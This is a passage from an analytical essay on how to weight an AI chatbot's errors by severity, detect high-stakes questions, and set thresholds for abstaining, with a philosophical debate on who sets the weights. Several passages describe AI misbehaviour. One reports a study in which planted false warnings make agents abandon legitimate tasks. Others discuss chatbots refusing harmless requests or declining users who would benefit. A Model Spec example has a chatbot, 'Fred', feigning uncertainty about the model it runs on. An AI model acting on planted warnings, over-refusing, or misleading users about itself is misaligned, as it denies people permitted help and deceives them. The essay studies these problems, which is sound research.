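A language model can apply these criteria about as consistently as a physician. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *MeditronFO* (2026) found that the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against physicians' judgments, and physicians scored 0.672 against each other's. However, the physicians and the model only judged whether an answer met a criterion, not how many points the criterion should carry, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a dangerous dose deserves −10 instead of −5 or −100.

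### ERRORQUAKE's severity scale

In Wang's ERRORQUAKE, people and models grade severity from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name gets a 1, a wrong year for a major event gets a 2, and attributing an event to the wrong person gets a 3. An invented book or court case gets a 4. An answer with one wrong claim that is central to the question gets about 2.5, so the wrong date for *The Godfather* would score about the same as the wrong daily limit for paracetamol.

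Two language models graded each answer. If their grades were within a point, Wang used the average. Otherwise, a third model graded the answer and Wang used the median. Three people also graded a sample of 519 answers. The table gives the intraclass correlation for each group. This is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between raters.

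| Raters | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One language model | 0.374 |
| Average of two language models | 0.545 |
| One person | 0.66 |
| Average of three people | 0.85 |

The higher figures for groups come from averaging, which cancels some of the raters' individual mistakes. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.66 and k = 3, this gives 0.85. A developer who uses one human grade per answer should expect 0.66. By the same formula, it would take ten language models to reach 0.85, assuming they didn't share the same mistakes. The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks, because Wang chose the human sample to cover the whole range of severity, which tends to raise r.

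The models also graded too harshly. An expert checked 340 answers that the models had given a 2 and thought a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. Some were correct answers whose many caveats the models had misclassified as uncertainty. A developer who trained a chatbot on these grades would penalize it for adding caveats to correct answers. In a pilot with 100 answers, the models gave nine answers a 3 or higher, and the human rater agreed on only two of them.

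These mistakes do less damage when the aim is to rank models. Wang summarizes each model's errors with a number b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. If N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher, then

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where a depends on the total number of errors. When b is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer. A smaller b means that the number of errors falls more slowly as severity rises. Across 15 models, the rankings by b from human and model grades had a correlation of 0.89.

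But the ranking by b depends heavily on how many levels the scale has. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking correlated only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels the correlation was 0.16. Wang concludes that people should use all nine levels. Yet the human rater in the pilot could reliably tell only six of them apart, so the ranking depends partly on distinctions that raters struggle to make.

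The relationship between b and model size is even less stable. Wang estimates b using only errors above a severity cutoff, which the method normally chooses separately for each model. With these separate cutoffs, the correlation between size and b was −0.56, meaning that the number of errors fell more slowly with severity in larger models. With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84, meaning that the number fell faster in larger models. Wang argues that both results are real, because the first describes the gravest errors and the second describes more ordinary ones. Whether larger models make relatively more grave errors therefore depends on how "grave" is defined.

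A smaller b also doesn't mean that a model makes more grave errors in total. Four models in the table all erred on about 59 percent of questions.

| Model | b | Errors of severity 2.5 or higher per 1,000 questions | Errors of severity 3 or higher per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.66 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 1.12 | 18.3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.05 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
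| Mistral-Medium-3 | 0.91 | 18.2 | 7.6 |

DeepSeek and Ministral are Wang's main example of models with equal error rates and different severity. Their values of b are very different, but they have the same rate of errors graded 3 or higher, and Ministral has more errors graded 2.5 or higher than DeepSeek. Qwen and Mistral-Medium are a better example, since Mistral-Medium made more than twice as many errors graded 3 or higher as Qwen. But each model answered about 4,000 questions, so Qwen made roughly 13 of these errors and Mistral-Medium roughly 30. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.4, even if every grade is right.

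### Why repeatability is not validity

Some studies report much higher agreement because they ask the same model to grade the same errors several times. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) studied speech recognition systems that transcribe words nobody said. GPT-4o mini graded each invented passage as minor, moderate or severe five times, and the five runs had a kappa above 0.79. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In ERRORQUAKE, where the two grades came from different models, kappa was between 0.29 and 0.37.

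Repeated runs show that a judge is consistent, but its grades can still be wrong. A judge that rated every error containing a number as severe would give the same grades on every run. Barański and colleagues don't report comparing the severity grades with human ones. They did test whether GPT-4o mini could tell if a transcript contained invented words. Only 30 percent of the transcripts it flagged did, although it was given the correct text.

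Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show that a judge can be consistent and still biased. They had 21 models choose the better of two answers and showed each pair in both orders. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for consistency across repeated runs but often favored an answer because of its position. Qwen favored one position about 69 percent of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have favored each equally often.

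Comparing different judges reveals disagreements that repeated runs of one judge can't. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86 percent of the time, but different judges agreed with each other only 76 percent of the time. A single judge's verdicts can also vary considerably between runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 percent of cases on one test.

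Model judges also differ in how they score harm. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five models grade 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, including false information, social harm such as stereotyping, and unnecessary cost. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm were about twice the jury's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for false information were 60 percent below it. *No-Harm-Jury* uses the median of the five scores so that no single model determines the result, but a median can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. One of the five models had also written the answers being graded.

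Raw agreement can also be high just because grave errors are rare. If two judges independently label a random 2 percent of errors as grave, they will agree on about 96 percent of the errors (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02), but their kappa will be zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern when judges labeled nearly everything safe. A study of severity should therefore report kappa or a similar measure, and compare the judges' grades with those of people who know the subject.

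### When the weights change the ranking

Even if everyone agrees on the grades, they still have to agree on the weights. The designers of current scales choose quite different ones:

| Scale | Least serious error | Most serious error |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | 1 | 25 |
| NOHARM | 1 | 24 |
| HealthBench | 1 | 10 |
| WHBench | 1 | 5 |

*WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, deducts 1 point for a formatting fault and 5 for a safety failure. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since a formatting fault is less serious than mild harm to a patient, but that makes WHBench's narrow range of penalties more surprising.

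Suppose system A makes 40 minor and 2 major errors on a test, and system B makes 10 minor and 5 major errors.

| Weight of a major error | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 + 2 × 5 = 50 | 10 + 5 × 5 = 35 | B |
| 10 | 40 + 2 × 10 = 60 | 10 + 5 × 10 = 60 | Tie |
| 25 | 40 + 2 × 25 = 90 | 10 + 5 × 25 = 135 | A |

B has 30 fewer minor errors and 3 more major ones, so it is better only if a major error is less than 10 times as bad as a minor one. MQM's weights of 5 for a major error and 25 for a critical one fall on either side of 10, so the winner would depend on whether raters call the same five errors major or critical.

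The weights rarely come from data about harm. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa based theirs on the literature on medical ethics and AI risks, and recommend that clinicians check them. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well models summarize medical studies, deducts 6 points for an invented citation and gives 5 for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. Its author drafted these point values, and physicians are still reviewing them.

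Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm because small changes to these weights hardly affected the ranking of models. This makes their ranking less arbitrary, though a stable ranking can still be wrong. In the example with systems A and B, the same system wins at every weight above 10, including 1,000 and 2,000, but this doesn't show that a major error is a thousand times as bad as a minor one.

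Raising negative scores to zero can also reduce the weight of a grave error. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench's official procedure allows a single conversation to score below zero and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) does the same for the newer HealthBench Professional, after adjusting each score for the answer's length. But *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises every negative score to zero, as does *EvidenceAgentBench*.

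If a poor answer earns 4 of 20 possible points and then loses 10 for a dangerous dose, its score falls from 0.2 to −0.3 under the official procedure, but only to 0 under the other one. Under that second procedure, an answer that already scores 0 loses nothing by adding a dangerous error.

### How rare errors widen the uncertainty

Large weights also make a score less precise, because it then depends on a few rare events. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers with 100 minor errors and 4 grave ones. If errors occur independently, the weighted total has a standard deviation of about

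√(100 × 1² + 4 × w²),

where w is the weight of a grave error.

| Weight of a grave error | Weighted total | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 120 | 14 | 12% |
| 25 | 200 | 51 | 25% |
| 100 | 500 | 200 | 40% |

With a weight of 25, the four grave errors contribute half the total and 96 percent of its variance. The total's 95 percent range is about 100 to 300, so a developer couldn't distinguish this chatbot from a considerably better or worse one. The weighted total would need almost 7,000 answers to match the relative precision of a plain count of errors. Even if a chatbot made no grave errors in 1,000 answers, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 3 per 1,000, which would add 75 points to the expected total.

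Grading mistakes make this worse. If raters grade two of the 100 minor errors as grave, they add 48 points to the total. The overgrading in ERRORQUAKE could easily add more to a weighted score than the real grave errors do.

Wang tested whether the number of grave errors can be estimated from the more common mild ones, using each model's errors on easy questions to predict its number of grave errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. There seems to be no good substitute for testing models on enough hard questions to observe grave errors directly.

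It helps to report the number of errors at each grade along with any weighted average. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average doesn't rule out a few errors that could kill someone.

### Potential harm and actual harm

Even the clinical scales record the harm experts think could happen rather than harm that occurred. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates of severe harm don't estimate how often patients are harmed in practice. The rates are calculated as if a doctor followed the advice completely and did nothing else. Few studies of medical summaries assess even potential harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

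Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Plans were better when physicians had access to AI, but the physicians often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. They may also have rejected some bad ones, which would make the AI's errors less harmful than their grades suggest. The study scored the written plans with the same severity weights and didn't follow any patients. To find out whether a severe error is really 24 times as bad as a mild one, researchers would have to record how often people act on each kind of error and what happens to them when they do.

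## Detection studies: estimating stakes from context

A chatbot that adjusts its caution to the stakes has to estimate them before anyone knows whether its answer is right, and usually without knowing why the user is asking. Researchers have built classifiers that need very little compute and separate dangerous-sounding conversations from harmless ones fairly well. They have done much less work on estimating how much harm a wrong answer to a particular question would do, which is the number needed to set an error penalty.

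### Four parts of the estimate

A wrong answer hurts someone only if the user relies on it and nobody catches the error in time. Let r be the chance that the user relies on the answer, u the chance that the error then goes uncaught, d the loss to each person affected, and n the number of people affected. The expected harm of a wrong answer is

H = r × u × d × n.

The last three factors make up the stakes, which we define assuming that someone relies on the statement. If a right answer is worth one point and we measure d in the same points, H is the error penalty λ.

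Suppose a novelist, a nurse and a parent each ask a chatbot how much paracetamol a 12-kilogram child can take in a day. The numbers in the table are invented, on the assumption that a right answer is worth the same to all three.

| | Novelist | Nurse | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of relying on the answer, r | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the error goes uncaught, u | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
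| Loss per person, d | 0.2 | 200 | 200 |
| People affected, n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm if wrong, H = λ | 0.09 | 9 | 99 |
| Confidence threshold, t | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The novelist will probably print the number, but the worst result of a mistake would be a complaint from a reader. An overdose would be as bad for the nurse's patient as for the parent's child, but the nurse would normally look the dose up and the hospital's software would catch most mistakes, while the parent has only the label on the bottle. If the nurse is writing a dosing chart for 20 children, H rises to 180 and the threshold to 0.994.

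A developer can't average each factor across all users and then multiply the averages. If half the people asking are nurses and half are parents, the average r is 0.6 and the average u is 0.35, which gives an H of 42. The true average H is 54, because the people who rely on the answer most also have the fewest safeguards.

If the chatbot sees only the question, the best it can do is use the average H of everyone who asks it. With equal numbers of novelists, nurses and parents, the average is about 36 and the threshold is 0.97. A chatbot that is 95 percent sure should then decline to answer all three, although the novelist and the nurse would have been better off with an answer.

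### Harm if the answer is wrong

The answer-or-abstain rule uses the expected harm given that the answer is wrong. Two other averages look similar and give the wrong threshold.

The average harm per answer is too low to use as the penalty for a wrong answer. If a chatbot gets 90 percent of its dose questions right and each wrong answer does 9 points of harm, the average harm is 0.9 points. A developer who used 0.9 as the penalty would set the confidence threshold for answering at 0.47 instead of 0.90. This happens because the average already includes the low chance of being wrong, and the threshold rule counts that chance again.

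Stakes can also be estimated from the average for the topic. Say one medical question in ten has an H of 99 and the others, about matters such as the history of a drug, have an H of 1. The average is 10.8, which gives a threshold of about 0.92 for every question. The chatbot would then answer dangerous questions when it was only 92 percent sure, and decline harmless ones that it had an 80 percent chance of getting right. The user's situation can mislead in the same way, since someone waiting in an emergency room may ask when *The Godfather* came out just to pass the time.

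Even a single question can have more than one H. Suppose a chatbot is 90 percent sure that a drug's daily limit is 4,000 mg. If the limit is actually 8,000 mg, the user takes less than they could have, but if it is 2,000 mg, they could take twice the limit. A good estimate of H would therefore depend on both the answer the chatbot is about to give and the ways it might be wrong.

### The price of a misjudgment

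Suppose the true penalty for a wrong answer is 99, but the chatbot estimates it as 9. It answers whenever its confidence is above 90 percent, when the threshold should be 99 percent. If it is 95 percent confident, it answers, and its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4. Abstaining would have scored 0.

Overestimating the penalty loses far fewer points than underestimating it. If the true penalty is 9 and the chatbot takes it for 99, it abstains when it is 95 percent sure and gives up an expected 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. In general, answering with confidence p is worth (1 + λ)(p − t) points, where λ and t are the true penalty and threshold. A misjudgment only matters when p falls between the true threshold and the mistaken one, so here a chatbot that is 80 percent sure abstains under either penalty.

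Because underestimating the stakes is so harmful, a small chance of high stakes is enough to justify abstaining. If the penalty is 99 with probability π and 9 otherwise, a chatbot that is 95 percent sure should answer only when π is below 1/9, since 0.5(1 − π) must be greater than 4π. A detector that flagged high stakes only when they were more likely than not would miss many cases where the chatbot should abstain.

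### Probes for high-stakes conversations

The best-known detectors are activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote messages that people might send in each. The messages varied in length, tone and style, and came in four languages.

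GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages rated from 4 to 7 and those with low-confidence ratings. They also removed messages with telltale words such as "minor", because a classifier that only counted words could get 88.9 percent of the labels right.

The study measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes conversation gets a higher score than a random low-stakes one. The best probe, which read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, scored over 0.99 on new texts of the kind it had trained on. It averaged 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and conversations with tool-using assistants. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to classify the conversations worked better, although the paper gives its score as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

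The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion needed by a prompted, medium-sized model with 8 billion parameters, because the chatbot has already computed the activity that the probe reads. A developer can also use the probe as a first filter. When McKenzie and colleagues sent only the 40 percent of conversations for which the probe's output was least certain to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, the combination did as well as running that model on every conversation.

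When set to flag 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 percent. To roughly estimate the benefit of catching 43 percent, suppose 5 percent of questions have a penalty of 99, the rest have a penalty of 9, and a chatbot is 95 percent sure of every answer. It scores 0.275 points per question if it answers everything, 0.356 if it abstains whenever the probe flags a question, and 0.475 if it always knows the true penalty. The probe would therefore provide about 40 percent of the possible gain if its flags corresponded to the true penalties.

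GPT-4o labeled both the training texts and the test conversations, so the AUROC of 0.916 measures agreement with GPT-4o. There is good reason to doubt that it also reflects how much harm a wrong answer would do. The researchers' own labels for a small sample matched GPT-4o's 87 percent of the time, but nobody recorded whether anyone came to harm. The prompt asked GPT-4o whether the situation was high-stakes and didn't mention the effects of a wrong answer.

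AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe could rank every conversation correctly and still not help determine whether the penalty should be 9 or 99. The researchers dropped the middle ratings, which made the test easier than real use, where many conversations probably fall in between. The probe also tended to underestimate stakes relative to GPT-4o's ratings, which is worse than overestimating them.

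Some of the probe's errors came from its sensitivity to particular words. It gave a high score to someone who had used the "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and a low one when the researchers deleted "emergency". It also missed risks in tasks that looked routine, such as looking up a stock price for a customer who is about to trade on it. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) describes a similar weakness in chatbots, which it calls consequence-blindness, where they refuse harmless requests that sound risky and help with harmful ones that sound safe.

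In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained some probes to detect high-stakes situations and others to detect replies that could injure someone who followed them. Three of the four test sets for harmful replies pair a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that responds only to the topic does no better than chance.

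The probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving after only 110 to 170 artificial examples. They also transferred well between kinds of real conversation. When Checkervarty trained them on one kind and tested them on others, their typical AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the probes for harmful replies. A serious situation therefore seems easier to recognize than a harmful reply. Even the probes for harmful replies don't estimate H, since a reply that gives the correct dose of a drug is harmless, but the same reply with the wrong dose may be deadly.

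### Rating the cost of each error

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, come closest to estimating H. Language models picked, from four questions at a time, the ones where a wrong answer would have the worst and the mildest consequences if an ordinary adult relied on it. A statistical model turned these choices into a severity score L for each of 15,000 questions, ranging from 0.07 to 105. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one based on the choices of 25 graduate students. The two rankings also agreed about which questions were more serious within the same source dataset, so the scores reflect more than the general topic.

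The order of the estimated stakes is more trustworthy than their size. If one question's estimate is ten times another's, the judges were about ten times as likely to pick it as the more serious of the two, but an error on it doesn't necessarily do ten times the harm. Everyone would agree that losing two dollars is worse than losing one, so this method would rate the larger loss as far more than twice as serious.

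Lei and colleagues also had to choose the unit. They set the median cost at 2, citing research on how people weigh losses against gains, and subtracted 2 points for refusing a question that has an answer. A model should then answer such a question when

p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L).

For half the questions, L is at most 2, so the threshold is zero or below and a model should always guess. The most serious question has a threshold of 0.97, lower than the parent's 0.99. A different median would give different thresholds for the same judgments.

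The judges rated the stakes of the questions separately from the models' answers, so their ratings were not distorted by knowing which answers were wrong.

The method assumes that the user relies on the answer, so it sets r to 1 for everyone and treats the novelist and the parent alike. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that real harm depends on the user's knowledge, the safeguards in place and the chance to correct the error, and that a benchmark can't specify all this for every possible use.

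### Keywords in medical advice

A simpler approach is to look for dangerous phrases in the answer. In February 2026, Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a risk-sensitive score for medical advice. It covers instructions to start or stop a treatment, warnings against a drug, doses, advice about urgency, high-risk medicines and overconfident claims. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand, so that telling someone not to seek care counts for more than a general remark about urgency. The score is

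(sum of the weights of the phrases that appear) / (1 + log(1 + length)),

where the length is in tokens. Doshi says that the weights only put the phrases in order of severity and don't measure harm, and that the score does not assess whether the advice is correct.

This is a serious limitation for a hallucination score. In one test prompt, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours wonders whether to wait at home. "Go to the emergency room" is good advice here, but it raises the score. A model trained to lower the score could learn to leave that advice out or to add filler. If a phrase has a weight of 3, lengthening the answer from 20 to 200 tokens lowers the score from 0.74 to 0.48, using natural logarithms.

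The experiments compared three small FLAN-T5 models and a small version of Phi-3 on 200 artificial prompts. None of the FLAN-T5 answers contained an explicit dose, so the comparison provides little evidence about dose errors.

The keywords might work better as a rough estimate of stakes than as a measure of error. A phrase such as "double your dose" marks a claim that could do harm if wrong, so a developer could require the chatbot to have more confidence before making it. The score wouldn't need to tell right advice from wrong, but the developer would still have to replace the hand-set weights with estimates of harm.

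### Do models respond to implied stakes?

Moon found that models often respond weakly even to a stated penalty. The evidence on whether they become more careful when a question only sounds serious is also discouraging, so developers may need a separate detector to estimate the stakes.

Lei and colleagues compared how Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol handled subjects in which errors are, on average, more or less serious. Each model's losses from needless refusals were about the same in subjects with more serious errors, which suggests that each has a general tendency to answer or refuse regardless of the stakes.

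The researchers also told four models to consider the consequences of an error before answering. The table compares the results with those from a plain instruction to refuse when unsure. Scores run from 0 to 1, and errors on high-stakes questions lower them more than errors on low-stakes ones.

| Model | No instruction | Refuse if unsure | Consider the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
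| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |

Prompting models to think about consequences worked better than the plain instruction for only one model and made almost no difference for Qwen3.7 Plus. Half of the questions had no proper answer, so any instruction that made a model refuse more often was likely to help. The test therefore measures models' willingness to refuse more than how well they weigh consequences.

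Other work shows that models react to implied stakes, but not always by becoming more careful. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) gave 12 models low-stakes and high-stakes versions of professional dilemmas, with the same professional duty in both. The models acted appropriately in 93.7 percent of the high-stakes cases and 83.4 percent of the low-stakes ones.

The average combines opposite effects. When a doctor had a duty to tell a patient something, Llama 3.1 70B did so every time if the consequences were serious and only 8.8 percent of the time if they were minor. When the duty was to keep a patient's secret, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, with Gemma 3 27B's score falling from 92.5 to 30 percent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that models tend to disclose more as a situation seems more severe, whether or not they should.

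*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports evidence that models explain probabilities less often when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious. If so, the frightened parent would be less likely than the novelist to learn how uncertain an answer is.

Developers might be able to strengthen a model's reaction to stakes by changing its internal activity. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, measured how Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity differed between 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts. They report that adding this difference made the model more hesitant. But in their main example, the prompt is about going for a walk and the altered reply is about buying a laptop, so the intervention may simply have confused the model.

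### When users misstate the stakes

A chatbot that can't infer who is asking can ask the user. If equal numbers of novelists, nurses and parents request the child's dose, a chatbot that is 95 percent sure of the dose scores 0 by declining them all. If it knew who was asking, it could answer the novelists and nurses, decline the parents, and average 0.48 points per request.

Estimating stakes from context works only if people tell the truth. A parent whom the chatbot has just refused to answer may ask again and say the question is for a novel. If the chatbot answers everyone who claims to be a novelist, its expected score is positive only if fewer than about 19 percent of them are really parents.

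A parent whose own losses match the penalty has no reason to lie about the stakes, because a 5 percent chance of a terrible mistake is worse for them than no answer. People have a reason to hide the stakes when the harm would fall on someone else, or when they think the chatbot is too cautious. They may also underestimate how often it is wrong. Telling the parent that the answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and where to check it, might reduce the temptation to lie.

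People overstate the stakes to get something they want, such as a more thorough answer, and sometimes to stop a system from working. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, found that false warnings in material that AI agents read can make them abandon legitimate tasks. Telling the agents to put caution first made this worse. In a test on seven cases, explicit warnings stopped agents more often than a factual description of the same risk, but this result did not hold consistently in a second setting.

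Xiao got better results by telling the agents to check each warning against trustworthy records before giving up. A hospital's chatbot could do something similar by using a login to confirm that the user is a nurse. A public chatbot usually has no record to check, so it has to allow that the novelist may have a sick child.

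## Argument and practice: who sets the weights

Deciding how cautious a chatbot should be requires estimating the harm of a wrong answer and judging how that harm compares with the good a right answer would do. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this judgment belongs to the expert who supplies a fact or to the person who acts on it. For chatbots, nobody has both the necessary knowledge and the right incentives, so it seems best to divide the job.

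### Should the expert decide?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientific work itself requires moral judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

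Rudner's required confidence is the threshold t, and the seriousness of a mistake determines λ. A scientist who accepts only hypotheses with a probability above 95 percent implicitly sets λ at 19. Rudner suspected that scientists often make such choices without noticing. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

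In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and should leave the decision to the people who act on those probabilities. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and no single threshold suits them all, since the same buckles might end up on trousers or on parachute harnesses.

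Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a 70 percent probability for a hypothesis means accepting another hypothesis, that 70 percent is the right number. But the theory of proper scoring rules supports Jeffrey here. Under a strictly proper score, an honest report has the best expected score whatever the stakes, so a forecaster can report 70 percent without choosing a λ. The stakes still affect how much work the forecaster should put into the estimate.

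Douglas (2000) answered Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* by arguing that value judgments enter before anyone has a probability to report, when scientists choose their methods and describe their evidence. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed tumors. Anyone who classifies a borderline slide has to consider whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed tumor, and the classification affects every probability calculated from the slides.

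In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends his conclusion. She argues that scientific advisers have to make value judgments partly because of the form they must report their results in. For instance, if a minister wants to hear whether an outcome is "likely" or "unlikely", the adviser has to decide how probable it must be to count as "likely".

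### The same dispute in chatbots

A developer who trains a model to abstain under an error penalty follows Rudner, because the model's own output then determines whether its evidence is good enough. The developer can instead follow Jeffrey by training the model to report its confidence and leaving the threshold to be applied later.

Douglas's objection applies to both. Before a model can learn its probability of being right, someone has to define "right". If a grader accepts 3,000 mg as the daily limit for paracetamol because a lower limit is safer, the model's reported probability already includes a judgment about harm. The choice of questions matters too. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) developed 64 questions about medicine and voting and concluded that experts must take part from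 the start for the resulting error rates to be valid or useful.

The parallel with Jeffrey's scientist fails because most users want an answer, not a probability. OpenAI has written this preference into the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to use phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" rather than percentages, unless someone asks for percentages. Someone then has to decide how unsure a model must be before it adds "I think", which is the kind of judgment Steele describes.

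Rudner's position also gains support from the fact that a chatbot usually talks to one person, who can explain what the answer is for, while a scientist publishes for readers with many purposes. Jeffrey's point about many uses is a strong argument against fixing one λ during training, but a weak one against choosing λ within a conversation.

### OpenAI's ranking

The same version of the Model Spec ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also asks for more caution when an error could lead to serious physical harm or financial loss. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI lists wrong medication doses among the errors it wants to reduce.

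A ranking doesn't determine what a model should do. Both sets of scores in the table follow OpenAI's order:

| Outcome | Lenient scores | Strict scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −2 |
| Confident wrong answer | −1 | −9 |

Suppose a chatbot is 70 percent sure of an answer. Under the lenient scores, a hedged answer has an expected score of 0.48 and a confident one 0.40, so the chatbot should hedge. Under the strict scores, the expected scores drop to −0.18 and −2, respectively, so it should abstain.

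OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The current version, from October 29, 2026, organizes its guidance around five values, including honesty and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This favors weighting errors by their stakes but doesn't specify λ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

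OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. This leaves more of the weighing to the model, although models aren't yet reliable at it.

### Five candidates

**Users** know best what they will do with an answer. OpenAI already gives them some control, since its October 2025 rules on expressing uncertainty are defaults that a user can change by asking for percentages or a best guess. But users often don't know how reliable the chatbot is or how much damage an error could do. They also have a conflict of interest when someone else would suffer the harm, as when a tired nurse wants a quick answer about a patient's dose.

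**Businesses that deploy a model** know their customers. A hospital can confirm that a user is a nurse, and the maker of a quiz app can assume that nobody will take its answers as medical advice. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI lets these businesses direct their own applications within set limits. OpenAI gives them broad latitude because it trusts that a business with overly restrictive rules will lose customers. Competition may discourage too much caution, but it could also reward too little, because customers notice a refusal at once and may never notice an error.

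A business may also want its chatbot to misstate what it knows. In one example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred replies that it isn't sure. OpenAI marks this reply as correct, but notes that misleading people may violate its usage policies.

**AI developers** can measure how often their models are wrong on each kind of question, but they can't see most users' circumstances. People pay developers for chatbots that answer questions, but a harmful answer can bring a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" among its goals, which the December 2025 version describes as protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A developer with that goal might give too much weight to errors that make headlines and too little to refusals that leave someone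 without help.

Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders compare them with what the models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models don't yet follow them fully.

**Professional bodies** know which errors hurt people. ISMP, a medication safety institute, publishes lists of "high-alert" medicines, such as insulin, where mistakes are especially likely to cause serious harm. Hospitals use the lists to decide which drugs need extra checks, and a developer could use them to decide which questions need a larger λ. Some medical benchmarks already use weights written by physicians. However, professionals have an interest in keeping their work, and may exaggerate the danger of advice that replaces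 an appointment.

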